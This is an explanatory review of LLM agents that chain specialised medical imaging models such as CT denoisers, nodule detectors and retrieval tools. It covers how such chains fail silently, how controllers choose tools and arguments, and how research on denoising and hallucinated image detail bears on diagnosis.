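# LLM agents that delegate to specialised expert models: how chains of tool calls fail and how they are checked

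## What a chain of expert models is and how an agent runs it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text. An LLM agent combines such a model with ordinary software that lets it search a database, run code or call another program, then use the result to choose the next step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. The harness repeatedly assembles the model's input, runs the tools and feeds back the results, without a person steering each step.

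Some of these tools are trained models. The controller is the language model that decides which tool to call, with what input, and when to stop. An expert model is a model trained for one narrow task, such as removing noise from CT scans or classifying chest X-rays, that the controller calls as a tool. A tool return is whatever a tool sends back (an image, a label, a score, a text or an error message). Calls form a chain when later ones use the returns of earlier ones. An intermediate output is a return that feeds a later step. Often no person looks at it, so an error there can reach the final answer unnoticed.

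### The tool-calling loop

Before the agent runs, a developer describes each tool in writing. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* lists three fields: a name, a plain-text explanation of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema that defines the inputs it accepts.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* uses a weather service as its example. A user asks about the weather in Paris. The model has no access to today's weather, so it produces a structured request with the tool's name, `get_weather`, and the argument "Paris". The developer's code runs the weather service, which returns a temperature of 25 degrees Celsius. The code adds this result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then either answers or produces another request, and the loop continues until it answers. Results can be plain text, structured data, files or images.

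Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." Claude, Anthropic's model, receives a tool's schema and output but never its code. This hardly matters for a weather service, but it matters a good deal for an expert model, because the expert model's reliability depends on which scanners and patients its training data covered and which scans its developers meant it for. The controller has this information only if a developer wrote it into the tool's description or output.

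A silent failure is a wrong tool return that has the expected form and carries no error message. For example, if the weather service returned 52 degrees by mistake, the loop would carry on as before.

### From ReAct to medical agents

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its usual form. At step t the agent has a context cₜ, the record of all observations and actions so far, and a policy π(aₜ | cₜ) selects the next action from a set A. *ReAct* enlarged this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a "thought", changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, but it becomes part of the context and so influences later actions. Tool outputs also become part of the context, so a wrong one stays in the record on which every later choice depends.

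The team tested the loop with PaLM-540B, a Google language model, and a simple Wikipedia tool that could open a page, find a string on it or end the task. On questions that draw on several Wikipedia passages, the loop did slightly worse than step-by-step reasoning without a tool (27.4% correct against 29.4%). It did better at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%). More importantly, the two methods failed in different ways. In a sample of 50 failed runs of each method on the multi-passage questions, invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without the tool and none of the failures with it. But 23% of the failures with the tool came from searches that returned nothing useful.

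It is unclear how much the written thoughts help. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's gains in sequential tasks such as AlfWorld, a text-based game, to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resemble the task. This objection applies mainly to agents that learn the loop from examples in the prompt. OpenAI now trains its models on the syntax of tool descriptions, and the loop remains a practical way to run tools whether or not the thoughts help.

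*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) used expert models as tools instead of Wikipedia. ChatGPT was the controller, and the models came from Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing them. ChatGPT first planned the subtasks, then picked a model for each from a shortlist of the most downloaded ones. The software ran the models, and ChatGPT summarised the results. In one example, the user supplies an image and asks for a new picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose. A pose detector processes the image, and an image generator takes the detected pose as its input. The plan contains only a placeholder for the pose, which the software fills in once the detector has finished. ChatGPT therefore commits to the second step before the first has produced anything. The same structure can occur outside medicine. A factory agent that filters a noisy vibration signal, classifies the machine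 fault and looks up the repair would pass its errors along in the same way.

Developers of medical agents soon adopted the design. MMedAgent, from 2024, gave a language model tools for several kinds of medical image, but Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MedRAX* that every new tool required retraining. To add a tool to their own chest X-ray agent, a developer only has to specify the tool's inputs, outputs and capabilities. The controller, GPT-4o, either answers, asks the user a question or selects a tool at each turn. The software stores the thought, the tool and the result in memory before the next turn.

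In one example, a user wants the main disease marked on an X-ray. GPT-4o calls a classifier, which returns 95% for effusion (fluid around the lung) and 86% for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). GPT-4o chooses effusion and sends the phrase "pleural effusion" to a second model, which returns the coordinates of a box. When the user then asks for an outline of the more affected lung, GPT-4o infers from the box that this is the right lung and calls a segmentation model for it. The model that draws the box receives only the phrase, without the classifier's scores, although the 86% for atelectasis stays in the agent's memory, where GPT-4o can still take it into account. Fallahpour and colleagues acknowledge that MedRAX lacks robust ways to quantify uncertainty.

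On the MedRAX paper's benchmark of 2,500 multiple-choice questions, MedRAX with GPT-4o as its controller answered 63.1% correctly, compared with 56.4% for GPT-4o alone and 39.5% for CheXagent, a chest X-ray model that MedRAX uses as a tool. GPT-4o wrote the questions from published case reports, so the size of the gap may be different for new patients. On one older set of image questions, GPT-4o did worse with the tools, scoring 85.4% alone and 82.9% as the controller of MedRAX.

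### Why the controller does not read the scan itself

A CT scan is a three-dimensional volume, usually a stack of hundreds of slices. In *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a review of more than 200 publications, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that most language models that accept images work on selected slices, a compressed version of the volume or the text of a report. Each of these reductions can drop a small nodule. Some models take in the whole volume, but Erdur, Scholz and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis*, describe this approach as costly and often imprecise about where a finding lies.

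Expert models can also supply measurements that a person can verify, such as the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. In *RadAgents* (2026), a system for chest X-rays, a segmentation model outlines the heart and chest, and a short script divides their widths. Whether delegation is worthwhile depends on the task. Ye and colleagues accept that selected slices or report text can be enough when they already contain the decisive evidence.

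By 2026 such agents ran fairly long workflows. Erdur and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 24 tools for brain MRI, which remove the skull from the image, align scans, outline tumours and measure their volume. A question about a single scan took about five actions on average, and a comparison over time about twelve. The scans stayed on the hospital's side, and the language model received only text and pointers to files. This protects patients' data, but it also means the language model cannot look at an outline and see that it is wrong. In its best-scoring configuration, GPT-5.4 made exactly the expected tool calls in 64 workflows, but 17 of those still ended in an answer that was not fully correct. Erdur and colleagues attribute this to the tools, whose quality limits how accurate the answers can be.

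Other systems give the controller a partial view. In *LesionAgent* (2026), which follows tumours across successive CT scans with 18 tools, the language model can request particular slices to check an outline, but it receives two-dimensional images while the tools work in three dimensions. *Meissa* (2026) includes tools that return new images, such as an enlarged crop, which the model can examine in its next step. The controller does not have to be a very large model. *RadAgents* runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and adds fixed clinical workflows, several cooperating agents and a library of similar cases. It reached 73.6% on the MedRAX benchmark, compared with 61.3% for the same model in a plain ReAct loop.

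### The example: a low-dose chest CT

A low-dose CT scan exposes the patient to less radiation but produces a noisier image. Suppose a hospital's agent receives such a scan and is asked to look for lung nodules, small round spots that are mostly harmless but occasionally an early cancer. The chain for this task has four steps.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | The original scan | A cleaned image in the same format |
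| Nodule detection | The cleaned image | A label, a score and a location |
| Retrieval | A description of the finding, in words or numbers | Guideline passages and reports of similar cases |
| Reporting | What the controller has gathered | A paragraph for the radiologist |

The detector receives only the denoised image, without the original pixel values or any indication of where the denoiser's estimates were uncertain or whether the scanner and dose were within the denoiser's intended range. Even a routine preparatory step can do harm. In some brain MRI runs, Erdur and colleagues observed agents removing the skull from images that no longer had one, which altered the images and made the tumour outlines worse.

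The controller gets a label from the detector and sometimes a score. If it keeps only the label, it can't tell a borderline negative from a confident one. In *RadAgent* (2026), a chest-CT agent, one tool return reads "Lung nodule: Negative (Prob: 0.4341)", while the final report mentions millimetre-sized nodules. Even with the score, the controller can't tell whether the detector was trained on scans like this one, or on scans that a denoiser had already processed.

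The finding next becomes a search query, which can be a phrase or a list of numbers. *MedScribe* (2026), for example, searches for reference cases using measurements from segmentation tools, covering 86 dimensions. Either kind of query contains the detector's conclusion. A nodule outlined at twice its true size will bring up cases with large nodules, and the query will not include any doubt about the outline.

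Retrieval returns paragraphs without their original context. For the brain MRI agent, a radiologist condensed the RANO criteria, the rules for judging how a brain tumour responds to treatment, into a short document of image-based rules. This document omits steroid doses and the patient's clinical condition, which the full criteria take into account. Retrieving similar cases can instead introduce findings from another scan. The system in *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) starts from a retrieved report and edits it to fit the new scan. In one published example, the retrieved text describes nodules of 3.9 and 4.3 mm. If the editing step missed such a sentence, the new report would include those measurements.

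The final report is fluent, but the radiologist cannot tell which statement is based on a 95% score and which on a 43% score unless the software also displays the intermediate outputs, as the MedRAX interface does.

### How developers grade the individual steps

Five measures recur in studies of such chains. The usual one for denoisers is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the cleaned image with a clean reference image pixel by pixel. It equals 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE) decibels, where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference. Higher is better. The Dice coefficient measures how closely the region a model outlines matches the region an expert outlines. If A is the model's region and B is the expert's, Dice is 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), which ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

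The detector's sensitivity is the share of scans with a nodule that it flags. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with a nodule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual frequency. If the detector is well calibrated, about 80% of the scans it scores at 80% contain a nodule. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the scans, so halving every score leaves it unchanged but ruins the calibration. A detector with an excellent AUROC can therefore still give the controller a score of 0.43 that the controller has no sound way to interpret.

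All five measures need a known answer, such as a clean reference image, an expert's outline or a confirmed diagnosis. Developers have these answers for their test sets, but nobody has them yet for a patient's new scan. Even if every expert model in the chain scored well in testing, its output for that scan may still be wrong.

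## How the controller chooses tools and where it goes wrong

A chain of accurate expert models still fails if the controller skips a tool it needs, runs the wrong tool, passes the wrong input or answers too early. A malformed argument usually triggers an error message, but the other mistakes often don't, and the chain ends in a report that looks normal.

### Whether a tool is needed

*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) treats the decision to call a tool as a problem of rational choice. A call is warranted if its expected improvement outweighs its cost, and on a tight budget the controller should first make the calls with the largest expected improvement. It therefore has to estimate how likely it is to be right on its own and how much the tool would help on this input. In the chest CT example, the decision to run the nodule detector is easy because the controller cannot read the whole volume.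 Whether to denoise the scan is harder to decide, because a scan that is already clean gains nothing from it.

General-purpose agents tend to call tools too often. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in 18 environments that mix tasks a model can solve alone with tasks that need a tool. Prompts that discouraged unnecessary calls also suppressed necessary ones. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, worked better. It removed 38% of the calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7%, while the best alternative with similar accuracy removed 4.2%. A hospital that rents its controller through a commercial interface generally can't use this method, because it has no access to the activations.

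Agents made the opposite mistake in *MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a medical test that gave 18 models 107 clinical tasks based on scans, pathology slides, figures and reports. Each task states a clinical goal without naming a tool, and clinicians verified a reference sequence of two to four tool calls for each one. The five tools read text in an image, describe the whole image, describe a chosen region, search stored web results and do calculations. None of them is an expert model, so the test mainly measures how well the agent controls its tools.

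GPT-5.4 had the best outcome accuracy, 31.54%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 31.32%. The best open model, Qwen3-8B, reached 27.80%. In 99.2% of the runs, the agent made fewer calls than the reference sequence contains. In a task comparing the kidneys of normal and mutant mouse embryos, GPT-5.4 called no tool and described the mutant kidneys as smaller and less branched, when they are larger and more branched. The prompt may have encouraged such shortcuts, since it allows the model to answer directly if it already knows the answer.

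### Choosing a denoiser

For *A-IDE*, Cho and Kim (2025) trained three copies of one denoising network, one each for the abdomen, the pelvis and the lungs. A new CT image goes first to BiomedCLIP, a model that scores how well a medical image matches a phrase. It returns a score for each of about twenty body structures, for example 0.9491 for the lungs and 0.0375 for the chest. The software puts these scores into a prompt with a short description of each denoiser, and GPT-4o chooses a denoiser by replying "Model 0", "Model 1" or "Model 2".

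Like the brain MRI agents, GPT-4o works from text alone, so it cannot detect when BiomedCLIP has misread the image. The model descriptions are also misleading. For example, the pelvis model is described as having "enhanced sensitivity for small pelvic lesions", although Cho and Kim trained it only to reduce pixel error. The prompt has no "none of these" option, so a head scan would go to one of three denoisers for the trunk, even though "brain" is on the list of structures.

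The benefit of this routing is small. A-IDE reached a PSNR of 43.42 ± 1.72 dB, compared with 43.06 ± 1.73 dB for one general denoiser trained on all the images. The 0.36 dB gain corresponds to about 8% lower mean squared error. Cho and Kim report no paired comparison, so it is unclear whether the gain is consistent from image to image. The pelvis denoiser alone reached 43.33 dB, but it is unclear whether this figure covers all the test images or only pelvic ones. If it covers all of them, routing added just 0.09 dB to the best single expert. Cho and Kim do not report how often GPT-4o chose the right denoiser. They also did not compare its choices with those of a simple rule, such as using the denoiser for the highest-scoring structure, or test whether the cleaned images improved diagnosis.

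In *AgentCT* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the controller examines the image itself. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that accepts images, to recognise three kinds of degradation: noise from a low dose, streaks from too few viewing angles, and artefacts from metal implants. The controller names the type and severity, then writes a structured command that selects one of three restoration models, or none if the image is clean. On 2,000 images from patients outside the training data, it named the type correctly in 95.7% of cases and the severity in 93.9%, and the software could read every command.

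In most of the errors, the controller confused images that had mild low-dose noise with clean ones. If it mistakes a noisy image for a clean one, the image reaches the detector without being denoised. This matters a good deal for half-dose scans, because the denoiser raises their PSNR from 35.84 to 48.17 dB. The opposite error sends a clean image through a denoiser, which can alter the image but not improve it.

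AgentCT's overall restoration score leaves these errors out. Chen and colleagues report 46.18 dB, compared with 44.93 dB for the best single network, but they used the true labels to send each image to the right model. If the controller instead passed 4.3% of the images as clean, and all of these were half-dose scans, the average would fall by about 0.5 dB, a large part of the 1.25 dB lead. This is a rough estimate, and the team lists a test with automatic routing as future work.

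After the restoration, the same controller checks the repaired image and can order one more step. This second check is weak because a controller that classifies a mildly noisy image as clean will probably do the same when some noise is left over. It also checks only for remaining degradation, so it may not detect that a small lesion has disappeared.

AgentCT would need further changes to work on the chest CT example. Chen and colleagues simulated the degradations, one at a time, on abdominal scans. They also limited the controller's view to densities between −350 and 350 Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1000. Most lung tissue is below that range and would appear uniformly black, hiding much of the noise in the lungs.

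### Choosing among models for the same task

A hospital may also have several expert models that do the same job. *Picking the Right Specialist* (Saha, Strong and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 disease detectors for chest X-rays on two outside datasets, Open-I and VinDr-CXR, and found that overall accuracy was a poor guide to choosing between them. The detector with the highest accuracy on Open-I, 84.08%, had a sensitivity of only 14.49%. Most of the correct labels are negative, so a detector can score well by rarely reporting a disease.

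The team therefore also used the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the precision (the share of positive findings that are correct) and R is the sensitivity. Their own selector, ToolSelect, learns from examples which detector to use for each image.

| How the detector is chosen | F1 on Open-I | F1 on VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.54% | 20.81% |
| Always the best single detector | 13.35% | 24.81% |
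| Best of ten existing selection methods | 11.98% | 24.44% |
| ToolSelect | 43.80% | 59.88% |
| Perfect choice for every image | 58.00% | 66.22% |

Each detector comes with a small reference set, usually 16 to 64 cases, that records the correct answers and the detector's predictions. ToolSelect gives more weight to the reference cases that resemble the new image. It computes a score rⱼ for detector j from the weighted cases, the new image, the question and the detector's prediction for that image. The probability of choosing detector j is exp(rⱼ) / Σₖ exp(rₖ), where the sum covers all the detectors that support the task. A detector that is mediocre on average can therefore be chosen for the kind of image it handles well.

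The gain is large, but all the candidate detectors have to run before ToolSelect can choose one, because the score includes each detector's prediction for the new image. Saha and colleagues also trained the selector on other images from the same two collections, so a new hospital would probably need its own labelled cases to get a similar result.

Choosing a better model can still lead to a bad report. In one published example, the reference report describes a 2.6 cm mass-like density over the lingula, which is part of the left lung, and possible cloudiness in the right lung. ToolSelect chose a model whose report described increased opacity on the right but a clear left lung, while five other selection methods chose a model whose report described clear lungs. Saha and colleagues present ToolSelect's choice as a success, although the resulting report misses the mass-like density.

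Selection becomes harder as the toolbox grows. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?*, tested the controller alone by simulating tools that always return correct results. In the revised version of their benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in matching tools to steps fell from 0.815 to 0.617 as they added redundant tools, up to a total of 169. The rate at which it completed the execution fell from 0.856 to 0.425. The planned sequences still looked plausible, but the controller increasingly passed the wrong intermediate output to the next tool.

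The team also removed tools that a task required. The controllers were better at recognising that a task was impossible than at naming the missing tool, which matters when an agent can request a replacement. In a further experiment with real software, the agent could have another system train the missing model. Training took between 12 and 29 minutes on average. The agent then executed 94.5% of the regular cases successfully but only 65.4% of the complex ones. Reviewers rated the clinical usefulness of the results at 4.2 out of 5 for regular cases and 2.1 for complex ones, with ten cases in each group.

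### Filling in the arguments

Demirhan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge*, audited the logs of their own entry in a competition on drug treatment. The entry's tools included services that look up drug labels. Over 2,079 questions, the logs contain 342,515 calls that lacked a required parameter, or about 165 per question. These made up more than 99% of all failed calls. The entry still answered 69.6% of the hidden test questions correctly, so its accuracy score did not show how often its tool calls failed.

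The answers also changed when questions were repeated, with 154 of 155 repeated questions receiving a different answer letter. The audit compared letters, so this count may overstate the problem if the copies listed their options in a different order.

Missing parameters are fairly easy to catch, because ordinary software can compare each call with the tool's schema before running it. Demirhan and colleagues recommend this validation. AgentCT's commands were all readable, which suggests that fine-tuning on a fixed format also helps. But neither measure ensures that a well-formed argument is correct. For example, a box drawn around the wrong lung still has four valid coordinates, and the tool will describe whatever is inside it.

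The MedCTA runs contain both kinds of error. When agents correctly chose the tool that describes a whole image, all 118 calls matched the schema. The tool that describes a region needs coordinates, and the arguments had some problem in 4 of the 10 cases where agents correctly chose it. In one case, GPT-5.4 received an abdominal CT showing a clot in the portal vein, which carries blood to the liver. It added free text to the arguments that described a chest CT with blocked lung arteries, and the call failed. Its final answer was pulmonary embolism. Validation would have caught the faulty format but not the misreading of the image.

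Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in 100 failures from their experiment with newly built tools. In 48% of them, the agent recognised the need for a tool but set its parameters wrongly. Only 9% occurred because the agent did not recognise that need.

### When to stop

An agent that stops too early answers without the evidence it needs. In MedCTA, stopping early was closely tied to failing to follow the correct sequence of steps. Qwen3.5-9B matched the reference sequence through the first step in 33.64% of tasks, through the second in 9.35% and through the third in 0.97%. No model succeeded even once under the strictest standard, which applies to the whole sequence.

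Matching the reference may not matter much, though. Claude Opus 4.6 never matched its first step, yet had almost the best outcome accuracy. In a pooled analysis by Ashraf and colleagues, 8.6% of the runs with the correct first tool ended in a correct answer, compared with 10.7% of all runs. Hard tasks may explain some of this. Still, the result suggests that there is often more than one way to reach the answer, or that agents often answered from general knowledge.

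One possible remedy is to make deciding when to stop a separate job. *MedToolica* (2026) describes an agent for abdominal CT that divides the work among five roles. One role only judges, after each tool returns, whether the question has been answered, and the loop runs for at most ten rounds. In one example, the agent tried to measure the liver and spleen before it had outlined them. The call failed, the agent ran the segmentation model, and it finished after four steps.

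The separate stopping role may not add much. On a task that compares the volumes of the two kidneys, this agent scored 66.8% and a plain ReAct loop scored 64.3%. On a task that compares lesions in different segments of the liver, the agent scored 63.5% and the loop 61.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The team did not test its agent without the stopping role.

Even an agent that stops calling tools at the right moment can misinterpret their results. When asked whether an organ was enlarged, the agent in *MedToolica* generally measured the volume correctly but applied the wrong clinical threshold. It scored 59.2%, while two models fine-tuned to answer directly from the scan scored 73.0%.

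### Control and clinical knowledge

A wrong final answer can mean that the controller lacks medical knowledge or that it used the tools badly. To tell these causes apart, Ashraf and colleagues supplied the correct next tool at each step and left the model to write the arguments and the final answer. They also tested some models on the same tasks without any tools.

| Model | Chooses its own tools | Receives the correct next tool | Has no tools |
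|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.54% | 49.50% | 60.74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.32% | 66.40% | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.64% | 49.50% | not reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.08% | not reported | 47.65% |

Giving the models the correct next tool raised accuracy by 18 to 35 percentage points. They therefore had considerable clinical ability that they failed to use when they ran the loop themselves. The first failures support this, since 58.3% were in formatting or handling a call, 41.6% were in choosing a tool, and almost none were in interpreting the evidence.

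However, this comparison does not fully separate the effect of tool choice from other effects. GPT-5.4 did better with no tools than with the correct ones supplied, so the tools or the format must have lowered its accuracy. Supplying the next tool also keeps the model from stopping early, so the gain does not come from better tool choice alone.

The format probably explains part of the result, because the models had to write their calls in a fixed text template instead of using the structured calls that their developers provide. GPT-5.4-mini followed the required format in only 5.36% of steps, while the smaller GPT-5.4-nano managed 33.93%, a gap that is hard to explain by general ability. A clinician who reviewed the reasoning in 144 runs also gave low scores, averaging 28.5 out of 100, so automatic grading alone doesn't explain the poor results.

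These scores date from June 2026 and cover the 18 models in that test. Later controllers may handle the format better, and a larger share of their errors would then come from choosing the wrong tools or misreading the results.

### Larger and smaller controllers

*MedToolica* also compares controllers ranging from 0.6 to 31 billion parameters. The larger ones generally failed less often. The smallest took more steps, used tools less consistently and often produced output that the software could not process.

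Larger controllers did not always fail less often. Nemotron3-30B had the lowest failure rate, and Qwen3-14B came close with about half as many parameters. GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 31 billion parameters, failed in more than 40% of cases. Qwen3-14B called a tool in 95.83% of its steps, but 32.17% of those calls failed. Its low overall failure rate suggests that it often recovered from them. A hospital would therefore do better to test controllers with its own tools than to choose one by size.

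In *MedToolica*, as in the brain MRI workflows, the expert models also limited the agent's accuracy. With a reliable segmentation model, the agent's estimates of organ volume agreed almost perfectly with the reference values (0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement). For the volume, diameter, location and number of lesions, agreement stayed below 0.2. The agent's lesion model often drew inaccurate outlines, and those errors carried into every later measurement. The fine-tuned models did no better on the lesion tasks.

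## What denoising can remove or invent

In the chest CT example, the denoiser runs first and can fail silently in two ways. It can smooth away a faint nodule, so that the detector never receives it, or add a small bright spot, which the detector processes like any other part of the scan.

### How a learned denoiser fills the gaps

A noisy scan is compatible with many slightly different anatomies, and a learned denoiser produces one output based partly on its training images. Developers typically train the network on pairs of noisy and cleaner images to minimise the mean squared difference between its output and the cleaner image. According to Sereda and Jha (2026) in *One Step Is Optimal*, the ideal output for this training is E[s | x], the average of all the clean images s that could lie behind the noisy image x, weighted by their probability.

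This average can nearly erase a faint lesion. Suppose a noisy patch shows a vague grey spot, and one in ten such patches in the training data contained a nodule, while the rest contained only noise. If the nodule would stand out from its surroundings by 100 Hounsfield units (HU), the denoiser that minimises mean squared error leaves a spot of about 10 HU. The signal shrinks more as the noise increases. When signal and noise are normally distributed with variances σₛ² and σₙ², this denoiser multiplies each component of the signal by σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₙ²), so it halves the signal when the variances are equal.

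Other networks learn to produce realistic images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network learns to distinguish the first network's outputs from real images, which penalises blurry averages. The first network therefore tends to produce one sharp, plausible version, which may contain structures the patient doesn't have. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a GAN that sharpened low-resolution CT scans turned one continuous loop of bowel into two. Elsewhere it made fatty tissue look like air, which radiologists are trained to look for in unexpected places. *DREAM*, a position paper on nuclear medicine (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025), reproduces a PET scan in which a denoiser also created false lesions.

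The detail a denoiser adds comes from other people's scans. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, point out that even a large training set may lack rare abnormalities, and that no later processing can recover a diagnostic detail the scanner did not measure.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory makes that last point exact. Let Y be the truth about the patient (nodule or no nodule), X the raw scan and Z the denoised scan. The mutual information I(Y;X) measures how much the scan reduces uncertainty about the truth, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. The denoiser works from X alone, so the three form a chain Y → X → Z, and the data-processing inequality follows:

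I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X)

Anyone who has X learns nothing more about Y from Z, so I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;X). The pair X and Z contains at least as much information about Y as Z does alone, so I(Y;X) = I(Y;X,Z) ≥ I(Y;Z).

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching result for accuracy in problems with two classes. The best possible classifier of raw scans makes no more errors than the best possible classifier of denoised ones. Intuitively, a classifier of raw scans can always run the denoiser first and then apply the best rule for denoised scans. Training the denoiser on thousands of other patients doesn't change this, because the best possible classifier is already based on the true distributions of scans with and without nodules.

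Denoising can substantially help a fixed classifier trained on clean images, because real detectors are not ideal readers. The classifier's decision rule fits its training images. Noise makes a new scan less like them, and speckles may start to resemble small nodules. Denoising makes the scan more like the training images again. It may remove some information, but the classifier could not have used all of that information anyway.

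Turgeman and Tirer regard this case as obvious and study a harder one, in which the classifier trains on exactly the kind of data it will later receive. They model each class as a cloud of points in d dimensions, with centres μ and −μ and variance σ² in every direction. The separation of the classes is S = ‖μ‖² / σ². The classifier estimates each centre from N examples and assigns a new point to the nearer one. Its error rate is approximately

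Q( √S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)) )

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. They then reduce the data from d to k dimensions without shrinking the distance between the centres. For every finite N, the error given by this approximation goes down.

The gain can be large. With S = 4, 50 training examples per class and 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives an error rate of 14.4%. Reducing the data to 100 dimensions lowers it to 3.8%, while an ideal classifier would reach 2.3%. As the training data grows, both classifiers approach 2.3% and the gain disappears.

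The proof depends on keeping the whole difference between the classes and discarding only irrelevant variation. A denoiser trained on pixel error isn't guaranteed to do this. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising*, tested this on simulated nuclear medicine images, some of which contained a faint signal of known shape on a random background. They approximated the ideal reader with a neural network and compared its performance before and after denoising. In the cases they studied, denoising could remove information the task required. The benefit to weaker readers varied from one reader to another.

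A hospital therefore needs to know how much noise harms its own detector before it can estimate how much denoising might help. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026), a lung nodule detector found 45.2% of 126 nodules in the original CT scans. Two levels of simulated dose reduction lowered this to 41.3% and 42.1%. Even a perfect denoiser could have recovered only about four percentage points in this test. Most of the missed nodules were also missed on the original scans. The simulation added simple random noise to finished images, so noise from a real low-dose scan might do more harm.

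### Two tests of denoising and diagnosis together

Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, tested diagnostic models on restored medical images. They degraded chest X-rays by simulating lower doses and brain MRI scans by leaving out part of the measurements. They then restored the images with a U-Net (a standard network for image-to-image tasks), a GAN and a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. Finally, they used diagnostic models trained on the original images to check the X-rays for 12 findings and outline tumours in the MRI scans.

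As the degradation increased, the PSNR of the restored MRI scans fell by more than 10 dB, but the Dice score of the tumour outlines varied by at most about 3%. On the X-rays, PSNR fell by about 3 dB and the mean AUROC varied by 1%. Wohlrapp and colleagues conclude that the restored images kept the features these tasks require. Performance dropped slightly more on the harder findings. With the U-Net, the AUROC for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) stayed at 0.91, while the AUROC for lung lesions fell from 0.79 to 0.77.

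Sereda and Jha found a less reassuring result in low-dose abdominal CT. They inserted small round artificial lesions into the scans and tested whether a mathematical observer could tell patches with a lesion from patches without one. They measured detectability, d′, which is the distance between the observer's average scores for the two kinds of patch, divided by the spread of the scores. They tested three network designs, each with three training methods and three random seeds, for 27 runs in total. For lesions 160 HU brighter than their surroundings, denoising lowered d′ in all 27 runs, by 7 to 8% on average, although the networks trained on full-dose scans had raised PSNR by about 4 dB.

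The studies differ in several respects that explain much of the apparent conflict.

| | Wohlrapp and colleagues | Sereda and Jha |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recognise 12 chest findings; outline brain tumours | Detect one small lesion at a known position |
| Reader | Neural networks with fixed weights | A linear observer fitted to each set of images |
| Lesion | Real disease, often extensive | Artificial round spots with a radius of 4 pixels |
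| Baseline | The original image | The noisy image |

The choice of reader matters because of the argument about ideal and fixed classifiers. The observer in the CT study adapts to the statistics of the images it receives, so it already accounts for the noise and has little to gain from denoising. A full-dose scan raised its d′ by only about 2%. The fixed networks in the other study could benefit from images like those they were trained on. But Wohlrapp and colleagues' main comparison is with the original images, so it shows how little was lost after restoration, not how much the restoration contributed.

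In the CT result, the loss of detectability occurred at 160 HU, the highest contrast tested, so it is not evidence that denoising erases faint lesions. The noisy scans already had a d′ of 6.06 at that contrast. If the observer's scores are normally distributed, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC is then above 0.9999 both before and after denoising, so the loss, though consistent, would hardly change any decision in this task. At 40 HU, where d′ was 1.51, supervised denoising raised d′ by 2.4% on average, which increases AUROC from about 0.857 to 0.863. The faint lesions that matter most for missed diagnoses therefore became slightly easier to detect.

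This doesn't settle the question for real nodules, which have irregular shapes and unknown positions and often lie next to blood vessels. Neither study used human readers, but together they suggest that ordinary denoising does modest damage on average, and that a hospital has to test it separately on the small lesions it cares about.

### What average scores hide

PSNR barely changes when a denoiser erases a small lesion. Suppose a denoised slice has 512 × 512 pixels and a typical error of 10 HU, which gives a mean squared error of 100. If the denoiser also erases a 40 HU nodule that covers 50 pixels, the mean squared error rises to about 100.3. PSNR falls by roughly 0.01 dB, far less than the normal variation between scans.

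Averages over diseases can also hide a change in one of them. The AUROC drop of 0.02 for lung lesions lowers the mean over 12 findings by less than 0.002. Averages over patients can hide a change that affects one group more than another, so Wohlrapp and colleagues compared how often the diagnostic models reported a positive finding in different patient groups, separately for patients with and without the disease. They used the larger of the two gaps as their measure of bias.

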